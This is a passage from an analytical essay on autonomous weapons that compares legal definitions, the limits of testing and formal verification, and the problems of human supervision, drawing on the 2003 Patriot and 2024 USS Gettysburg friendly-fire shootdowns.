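Lundgren and Wood's main objection to strict definitions such as Taddeo and Blanchard's is about testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. If a weapon can rewrite its own rules in service, the version used in combat may differ from the one reviewers examined. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Lundgren and Wood conclude that a weapon that changes itself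 would breach both articles. A definition that requires self-change would therefore make all autonomous weapons unlawful, and the term would be no use for debating which of them to allow.

The argument works against definitions that require learning in service, but Taddeo and Blanchard's definition has no such requirement. It requires only that a system change its internal state, and changes to the rules are optional. The base's automated defence meets that condition, yet an engineer could still check all 96 of its combinations by hand. Lundgren and Wood's stronger objection is that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers criticise autonomous weapons on the assumption that the weapons keep learning.

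Their legal conclusion is also too strong. Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States or Türkiye. Reviewers might approve a weapon that learned only within limits they had tested, for example by adjusting its estimate of the wind.

Broad definitions, by contrast, group together weapons that have little in common. The American one covers landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile interceptors. Lundgren and Wood add that, read literally, it also covers military dogs, human soldiers and a chatbot that chooses whom to message in a propaganda campaign, though few people would read "weapon system" that way. The word "can" is a more serious problem. On a strict reading, a weapon whose targeting has broken down can no longer select targets, so it falls outside the definition just when someone needs to correct it.

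Their alternative starts with a base definition, which covers machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. Landmines are a doubtful fit, because the definition requires a weapon to identify its target. Users then narrow the definition by adding modules, such as the weapon's level of autonomy, which of its functions are autonomous, whether it learns in service, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it moves. A treaty could then ban weapons that learn in service without affecting the Harpy.

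One module, "autonomy of level n", leaves the choice of scale open and brings back the problem with single-number scales, though the module for functions helps. None of the suggested modules covers whether operators can recall the weapon or how long it runs unattended. Lundgren and Wood say their list is incomplete, so modules for these could be added, and they would probably be the most useful ones for rules on correction. The scheme also lets governments choose modules that exclude their own weapons, much as Britain's definition did.

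Strict definitions of autonomy have more merit than Lundgren and Wood allow. Other treaties already deal with landmines, and a narrow definition lets reviewers concentrate on the systems they find hardest to predict. The British test may also have become more useful since 2017, when it seemed to describe science fiction. In 2026, Scout AI's Fury took a typed order, planned a mission and destroyed a truck. Whether Fury "understood" the order is debatable, but it turned a person's general intent into detailed actions.

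### Which weapons have to meet the rules

The agreed elements require human judgement and control over these weapons. At a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair explained that people must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The ICRC (2026) called the definition the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged governments not to narrow it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so none of this is binding yet.

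No court has ruled on how the definitions apply to particular weapons. On a plain reading, they would sort five systems as follows:

| System | US directive (2023) | British doctrine (2017) | Taddeo and Blanchard | UN wording (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Fits, but outside the rules | No | No | Doubtful |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Patriot | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
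| Armed agent that plans from a written order | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that hacks enemy networks | Outside the rules | Arguably | No | Only if it can kill |

The American and UN definitions mainly cover weapons that can attack without anyone intervening, whereas the British test covers weapons whose reasoning may be hard to follow. Either trait can prevent people from correcting a weapon. The Harpy does not count as autonomous under the British test, yet its crew may not know which radar it will attack. The American directive does not apply to the hacking agent, even though its reasoning could be very hard to follow.

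A weapon that meets the definition may still be exempt from the strictest checks. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons but exempts others, including certain supervised defences. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had needed such a review by 2019, seven years after the directive's first version.

All four definitions also leave out software that finds and ranks targets for a person who then gives the order to fire. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat this chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. An error in it could send many weapons to the wrong place, even with a human in the loop for each one.

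## Predicting failures: why complexity outgrows testing

Operators who know in advance which situations will make a weapon fail can keep it out of them. They learn this by testing the weapon, reading its rules and using it, but they learn less from each of these as the weapon does more of the work itself.

A complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, and Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding that such systems are unpredictable in general. But operators lose a clear idea of the conditions in which the system will stop behaving this way. Some of this loss is deliberate. People build self-driving cars because nobody can list in advance every moment at which a car will have to brake, and weapons that search for targets because nobody knows beforehand exactly where the targets will be. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, also observes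 that operators increasingly struggle to predict how a system will perform against an opponent who adapts to it.

### Combinations of conditions

An engineer could check all 96 combinations in the rules of the base's automated gun by hand. A more complex system's behaviour might depend on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the satellite signal is present. Those conditions form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2) but about 1.07 billion combinations of answers (2^30). Testing every combination at one per second would take 34 years. Ten more conditions would raise the number of pairs only to 780, but the number of combinations to 1.1 trillion and the testing time to about 35,000 years.

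These figures leave out order and timing. Ten of the conditions can become true in 3,628,800 different orders during a mission. It may also matter whether a sensor drops out a second before the weapon picks a target or a second after. If an agent stores notes, everything it has recorded is also part of the input.

A more self-reliant weapon has to handle more conditions, even when its software is simple. A Harpy searches for hours, so it will meet more radars and more changes on the ground than a HARM missile, which flies for minutes. A crew that approves each shot can deal with some unusual combinations of conditions as they come up, so engineers have fewer to get right in advance.

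Testers may not need to try every combination, though. If a fault appears whenever two particular conditions coincide, any test that includes both will trigger it, whatever the other 28 conditions are. Each test sets all 30 conditions, so it covers one of the four possible settings of every pair. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four settings of all 435 pairs.

Real faults do seem to depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions it took to trigger known failures. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated one needed four. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six. For a program with 20 inputs of ten values each, exhaustive testing would take 10^20 tests,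 but Kuhn and his colleagues estimate that about 20,000 could cover every combination of four inputs. The US standards institute NIST reports in *Our Research Program* that the limit of six has held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

This is a good reply to the argument from large numbers, but it is weaker for weapons than for browsers. The closest match to an autonomous weapon in the data is Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of a NASA spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that kept its planner from reaching a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for real-time software that depends on the sequence of events, as most weapon software does. A failure record can only contain faults that somebody has triggered,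 so faults that need eight conditions may exist without appearing in it yet.

### Errors that testing leaves behind

Crossing the international date line was enough on its own to cause the F-22 fighters' failure. Scharre notes that testing had not revealed the problem. Testing every pair of conditions would not have revealed it either, unless someone had included longitude or the local date among the conditions.

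Kuhn and colleagues give two similar cases. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal speed was higher than the Ariane 4's, which caused a number conversion in the software to fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field crashed the network and disabled the whole ship. Each of these failures came from a particular value that the testers had not tried, rather than from a rare combination. Testers of a weapon that roams more widely have more values to think of.

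Estimates of how many such errors remain in a large program are partly guesswork. At the best error rates Scharre cites, the F-35's 20 million lines of code would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and at the industry average they would contain 300,000 to a million. These figures are extrapolated from software in general, not counted in the F-35. Because the F-35 has a pilot, they are evidence about the effect of program size but little evidence about self-reliance. More self-reliant systems have larger programs only where taking over a person's job requires more code, as it does for driving through a city but perhaps not for homing in on a radar.

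### How many clean tests are enough

If testers can't find every error, they can still try to measure how often the weapon fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

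A system that completes a hundred trials without failing could still have a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten live trials a day. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

The number of failures to expect at a rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on how many judgements the weapon makes. Fifty loitering munitions that each examine 200 objects would make 10,000 judgements and, on average, get one wrong. If a person chose each target and each munition examined only that one, the same software would make 50 judgements.

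The rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Passing 30,000 trials in a desert shows little about how a weapon will behave in a town. Even realistic trials can go out of date, because an enemy who finds one input that fools the weapon can use it repeatedly. Strictly, any software change also restarts the count.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such testing would take for software as reliable as life-critical systems require, which they set at a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 units running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure.

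Engineers can instead track how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing bugs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. But the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Few weapons need to be that reliable, and many make decisions far less often than flight controls, which process at least ten inputs a second. By Butler and Finelli's formula, engineers could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years for a system that takes one input a day, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. Simulated tests might run that fast, but someone would still have to establish the right answer for each one, and the simulator would have to resemble the battlefield. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational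 Design Domains* (2026) lists the lack of a known right answer, which testers call the oracle problem, among the reasons ordinary testing works poorly for machine learning.

Another way to gain reliability with less testing is to run several programs and take a majority vote. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), a NATO workshop report, Kott, Thomas and colleagues expect autonomous agents to introduce "whole new classes of errors" and suggest voting among three implementations as one remedy. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

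The trouble is the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have by chance. It is also impractical to show by testing that joint failures are rare enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a century and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would think the system some 300 times more reliable than it is. Networks trained on the same images would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

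### Learned components on unfamiliar inputs

Testers of ordinary software save effort by grouping inputs that the program should treat alike. If they know the base's gun has a threshold at 1,500 metres, they can test a distance on either side and skip most of the others. A neural network has no written thresholds, so testers don't know where its behaviour changes, and it may respond differently to two images that look the same to them. They can only test a sample of images, and what they learn applies to images like those in the sample.

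A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested target recognition on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. A modern network scored 99.1% on a standard set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network on the strip of ground that remained. It still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, because the ground differed between the vehicles' images. A high score on this test is therefore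 poor evidence that a network recognises vehicles.

Shaya also trained a network on 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple kinds of terrain. It scored 96.8% on new images from that terrain and 22.8% on images from a factory site, a city and woodland. When the images showed only the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8% on the new scenes. The drops are this large partly because the benchmark is designed to be hard, with little variety in the training scenes. A military with more images should do better, as long as they come from the places where it ends up fighting.

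A change in viewing angle had a similar effect. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, and 26% when the difference was 45 degrees. Adding training images from the new angle for only some vehicle types made recognition worse for the others. At the 45-degree difference, the network recognised a vehicle type 22.4% of the time if it had been trained on no types at the new angle. The figure fell to 9.0% if it had been trained on most of the other types at that angle, because it mistook the missing type for one of those. A weapon trained on many images of enemy trucks and few of local civilian trucks could similarly mistake a civilian truck for an enemy one.

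Some networks do better. *SULAND v2* (2026) tests detectors that look for landmines in camera images from drones and ground robots. All of them lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the one that held up best fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A network that is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs could still be safe if it detected that they were unfamiliar and gave no answer. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), a classifier's score for minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72 on new data, but the share of minivans it left unclassified rose from 2.4% to 25%. In a weapon, leaving an object unclassified could mean holding fire.

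Operators can't count on a network to recognize unfamiliar inputs and refrain from acting on them, however. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that modern networks often give confident wrong answers to such inputs. The study compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well a network detected unfamiliar ones. The network with the best test score may therefore not be the best at refraining from action when an input is unfamiliar.

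### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

A system may fail even if every component passes its tests. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in.

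Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was minor, and an engineer testing the seal would have had no reason to think about the valves.

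Scharre applies the theory to weapons, including the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Making a weapon more self-reliant tends to tighten the coupling, because it removes the pause in which a person decides. In the case of the base's automated gun, a gust of wind behind the hobby drone was enough to remove that pause.

The claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of anything with a failure rate above zero and the theory gives no way to work out the rate. The theory's more useful point is that safety devices are also parts that can interact, so adding more of them may not make the system easier to predict.

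The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All three seemed complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors and letting junior staff halt an operation.

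The space shuttle is a comparable case in software. Its code ran to about 500,000 lines, which would contain 50 to 250 errors at the best of the usual rates. Scharre says teams of NASA engineers painstakingly reduced that number to zero, but he thinks the same process would be unworkable for programs with millions of lines. Automation can itself improve reliability, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that it has made airliners and nuclear plants safer.

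The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents and thought they fitted Perrow's theory better, although none had led to an accidental nuclear explosion. The high-reliability research is less reassuring about self-reliant weapons than about carriers. A carrier's crew launches aircraft day after day and learns from each mistake, but a weapon may not meet a capable enemy until a war has started. The organisations in the research also depend on people who notice small problems and step in. People can do this while building, testing and preparing a weapon, but not once it is flying out of contact.

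### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification avoids the counting problem. Engineers write a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A second program checks each step of the proof. Such a proof would probably have caught the F-22's error, because it would have covered every longitude even if no one had thought of the date line.

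The obstacle to proving software correct used to be the labor involved. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later had engineers use seL4 on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. Hackers who started with control of its camera software could not break into the rest of the system. This is good evidence that proofs can work in a real military aircraft, at least for keeping one program from interfering with another.

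Language models are now making proofs much less work to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also exposed hundreds of errors that automated testing with random inputs had missed.

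Later that month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers everything one compiled program does on an ordinary type of processor. Unlike proofs about source code, which usually have to assume that the compiler translating the code for the machine has no bugs, this proof does not need that assumption.

The fall in the cost of formal verification undermines the argument that big programs must contain thousands of unknown errors, but it has not yet reached programs as large as the F-35's. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* still puts the lower-risk projects at under 200,000 lines, a hundredth of that size. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, also argue that verification is only practical if engineers plan the system for it from the start.

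A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, under the assumptions they made. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries will not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The proofs don't show that the output is right. A weapon's software could meet the same standard and still attack the wrong vehicle.

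Engineers could prove that the base's autonomous gun fires only when firing has the lower expected cost. Even with a valid proof, the gun would shoot down a hobby drone at dusk if the classifier estimated a 30% chance of an attack. To rule that out, engineers would need a mathematical description of what a harmless drone looks like in every light, which would make a learned classifier almost unnecessary. It would be much easier to prove that the gun follows a written rule, such as one against firing into the civilian corridor.

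## Noticing and understanding a failure: the limits of human supervision

Testing and proof don't remove every fault, so someone has to notice the remaining ones in the field. For supervised weapons, a crew watching a display does this. A crew that expects the machine to misidentify something every hour will watch for mistakes. If the machine has been right for six months, the same crew may be bored, out of practice and inclined to trust its identifications.

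### The job that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when few machines had much software. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated a process because they thought human operators were unreliable. The designers then left the operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate, including watching the automatic controls and taking over if the controls failed.

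In experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators log the readings, but this is of limited help because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators also lose skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only monitored for years may be a beginner again. Operators who run a plant by hand also know its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. A person who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act without that knowledge.

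Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the camera on the base's gun slowly came loose, the tracking software might correct the aim a little more each hour. The crew would see accurate tracks until the software could no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, although engineers usually admire machines that keep working despite faults.

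A computer's decisions are the hardest thing to supervise, and Bainbridge called supervising them "an impossible task". Engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster, so the supervisor can't check its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

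However, a supervisor doesn't have to repeat the computer's calculation if they know something the computer doesn't. If the photographer had phoned the base that afternoon to say that a hobby drone would be flying nearby, the crew member who took the call could have overruled the gun's software without understanding anything about its classifier. A crew that had only the software's output would be in a much weaker position to overrule it.

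Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls the general problem the "automation conundrum". *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports her view that the more automation is added to a system, and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. This matters only while the machine still needs people to step in.

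*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published by the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist under Endsley, describes how supervisors are slow to detect that something has gone wrong and then slow to work out what it is. The report attributes these delays to displays that leave out necessary information, long periods of monitoring, and the change from doing a task to watching it. It adds that even highly trained pilots have not understood every mode of their automated flight controls. A more capable weapon will tend to have more modes, so its crew will have more chances to be wrong about which one it is in.

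### Why crews come to trust a good machine

People trust a machine more with each success, and up to a point they should. Suppose a crew member suspects 90% of the machine's wrong identifications and, by mistake, 1% of its correct ones. If the machine is wrong once in 100 identifications, then in 10,000 identifications the crew member will suspect 90 of the 100 errors and 99 of the 9,900 correct identifications, so nearly half of the suspicions will be right.

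Now suppose that engineers improve the machine until it is wrong only once in 10,000 identifications. The crew member is as good at spotting its errors as before, but fewer than 1% of their suspicions will be right. They will learn from experience, correctly, that their doubts about the machine are nearly always unfounded. Acting on a doubt may still make sense if it only means holding fire for a few seconds, but during a missile attack that delay could get the crew killed.

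Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, even when evidence against it is visible. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries do a military identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

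The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trained crews. It also compared people with different levels of existing knowledge and didn't train anyone. Still, it suggests that a short familiarisation course could leave a crew worse off than no course, by giving them confidence in the machine before they learn where it fails.

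Bad advice can also do more harm than no advice. *Autonomous Horizons* reports that people take time to combine a decision aid's recommendation with their own view of the situation, and that a faulty aid makes them more likely to choose wrongly. An air defence crew may therefore do worse when the computer has wrongly labelled a dot as a missile than when the dot has no label.

### Experiments on taking back control

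In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies written rules to give advice, and tested what happened when it failed. The people who understood the situation less well also took longer to decide by themselves. How much control they had kept while the system was working made a large difference, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to preserve awareness best.

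The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation combines how many parts of a job the machine does with how much of each part it does. Manzey and colleagues illustrate this with alarms in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). A general alarm has the lowest degree, an alarm that names the problem has a higher one, and an alarm that also advises on a response has a higher one still.

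The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive if more automation goes with a higher score. It averaged them across the experiments:

| What the experimenters measured | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

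More automation thus went with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a failure. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when automation went beyond helping people analyse a situation and began to select the action. Patriot does this even in approval mode, because its computer proposes the target.

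The correlations show the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, but not its size in seconds or errors. The failure result is also less solid than it may seem, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped by hand after a breakdown. Performance fell with more automation in five of the nine, including Endsley and Kiris's, where the correlation was −0.84. Two found no relation, and two found a weak relation in the opposite direction.

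Automation sometimes raises people's awareness of the situation instead of lowering it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. Awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation. A machine that takes over tiring work can leave people with more attention for the situation. A machine that carried out the actions also helped people most, but only while it worked, and they recovered less well from its failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

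The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms and thought the evidence for the effect in complex work was weak. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant, and did not find the predicted trade-off. They had already expressed growing doubts about the effect in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

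Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, reply that this was not a proper test. The theory holds that automation helps people in normal running, and that relying on this help makes them perform worse when the automation breaks down. If the degree of automation made no difference in the simulator even while everything worked, people had no added help to rely on.

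The reply is logically fair, but it doesn't make the theory a reliable guide to practice. If more automation can make no measurable difference to expert crews in a realistic control room, a designer can't assume that it will make a weapon crew worse by any particular amount. In a later exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that models of this kind depend on data that "we largely do not have". Research on cars is unsettled too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find that drivers look away from the road much more often when the car partly drives itself, while others conflict with that finding.

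Like plant operators, weapon crews train for years and work in teams with written procedures. But a nuclear plant operator often has minutes to think, and nobody is trying to deceive them. The laboratory results probably apply best to a crew that has little to do for hours and then has to make a judgement within a minute, as is often the case in air defence.

### Patriot in 2003: a wrong label and a wrong mode

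On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait guarded by an American Patriot battery. The first landed safely. The battery's computer classified the second as an anti-radar missile.

Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) summarise the British inquiry's findings. The computer's criteria for such a missile were so generic that the Tornado's flight profile fitted them. The crew had about a minute to react. Their training had taught them to act quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered generic threats but not false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters and other units only through a radio relay.

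The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, should have provided another check. The American investigation concluded that it was probably not working, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026). The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

Scharre regards a person who must approve each engagement as a natural fail-safe. In this case the crew's approval added almost nothing, because they had no good way to get information the computer didn't already have. They did have one useful fact, which Shukla notes: nobody expected anti-radar missiles in that area. Shukla adds that a deliberate pause might have given the system time to classify the aircraft correctly, but the crew's training worked against pausing. Shukla quotes an American Patriot platoon leader on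 exercises with too much happening at once: "all it trains you to do is just react".

In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot crews in Iraq saw a ballistic missile heading towards them on their displays, according to *Army of None*. No such missile existed. Interference between radars standing close together had probably produced the track. The crew had not decided to fire, and their launchers were on standby and could not fire. A commander then ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. Because the system was in auto-fire mode, it fired at the false track once the launchers were ready. The interceptors found no ballistic missile and homed in on an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

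In this case, the false track mattered less than the crew's mistake about which mode Patriot was in. The people who gave the order meant it only as an instruction to prepare, but in that mode, carrying it out made the system fire. Once the track existed, Patriot's software behaved as its designers intended, and the crew could have seen the mode setting before they obeyed the order. This is much better evidence than the Tornado case that self-reliance makes failures harder to catch, because in approval mode the same crew, false track and order would not have been enough to cause a launch.

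Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The 18% rate indicates how far to trust a Patriot launch, while the rate per sortie measures how much danger Patriot posed to a pilot.

Neither figure is precise. With only 11 engagements, a 95% confidence interval for the share of mistaken ones runs from about 2% to 52%. The second rate includes many flights that never came near a Patriot battery, so it understates the danger to those that did. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance afterwards, thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If so, such errors were rare enough that a crew could serve through the war without seeing one.

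### USS Gettysburg in 2024: a fault that the crew had seen before

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for an aircraft carrier group in the Red Sea. On the evening of the 21st the group attacked Houthi positions in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles. The Gettysburg's crew depended on IFF and on Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions.

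IFF and Link 16 had both been failing. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the preceding week, when there should have been none. In the last five hours IFF failed five times, and the crew reset it each time without reporting the failures to their superiors. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

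Some jets were still in the air, but observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. At 23:23 Greenwich time the crew detected two approaching objects, which their system showed as "unknown". These were F/A-18 Super Hornets coming back from refuelling other aircraft. The first had slowed to 300 knots and checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The Gettysburg's crew took it for an anti-ship cruise missile, announced the engagement by radio and fired within about two minutes of detecting it. About 40 seconds later they fired at the second jet.

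The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The crew of the second accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out just before the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Meanwhile, someone had radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy's investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

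The official findings mostly concern people. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts hard enough. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators thought the captain had enough information to know better, and they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose.

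People chose to fire both missiles, so the case is weak evidence that self-reliant weapons are harder to supervise. But it does show that a crew can lose track of whether an automated aid is working. TWZ reports that the people on watch did not know that IFF was down. The aid had been failing several times a day, so the usual explanation, that people come to trust a system after long success, doesn't fit. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that it was working. Faults that come and go may be especially hard to supervise, because each reset makes the system look repaired.

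A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board" on ships with Aegis, the automated combat system that the Gettysburg uses. Even a perfectly alert crew would have had trouble recognising a design flaw from their own displays.

The chain of command shared a weakness with supervised weapons. Shukla explains that the group worked by "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own unless a superior countermands them. A human on the loop supervises a weapon in much the same way, though here the superior was supervising a crewed ship. The supervisor was late here too, so some of the difficulty that writers attribute to automation probably belongs to any arrangement in which an action goes ahead unless someone stops it.

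### What displays and training can do

One remedy is transparency, which means designing displays that show what the automation is doing and why. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) argues that nuclear operators need to be able to understand and predict what automation does. The evidence that transparency works is good for simple automation but poor for anything more independent. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that it improved operators' performance when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. A third experiment found no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures by itself.

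This result is discouraging for autonomous weapons, which resemble the procedure-running software more than an automatic valve. A display can show a valve's position completely, but it is harder to show a planner's reasons, and harder still to show those of a classifier with millions of learned parameters. A designer could display the probability that the base's gun assigns to a drone, but the crew would still not know whether the classifier had mistaken a hanging camera for a grenade.

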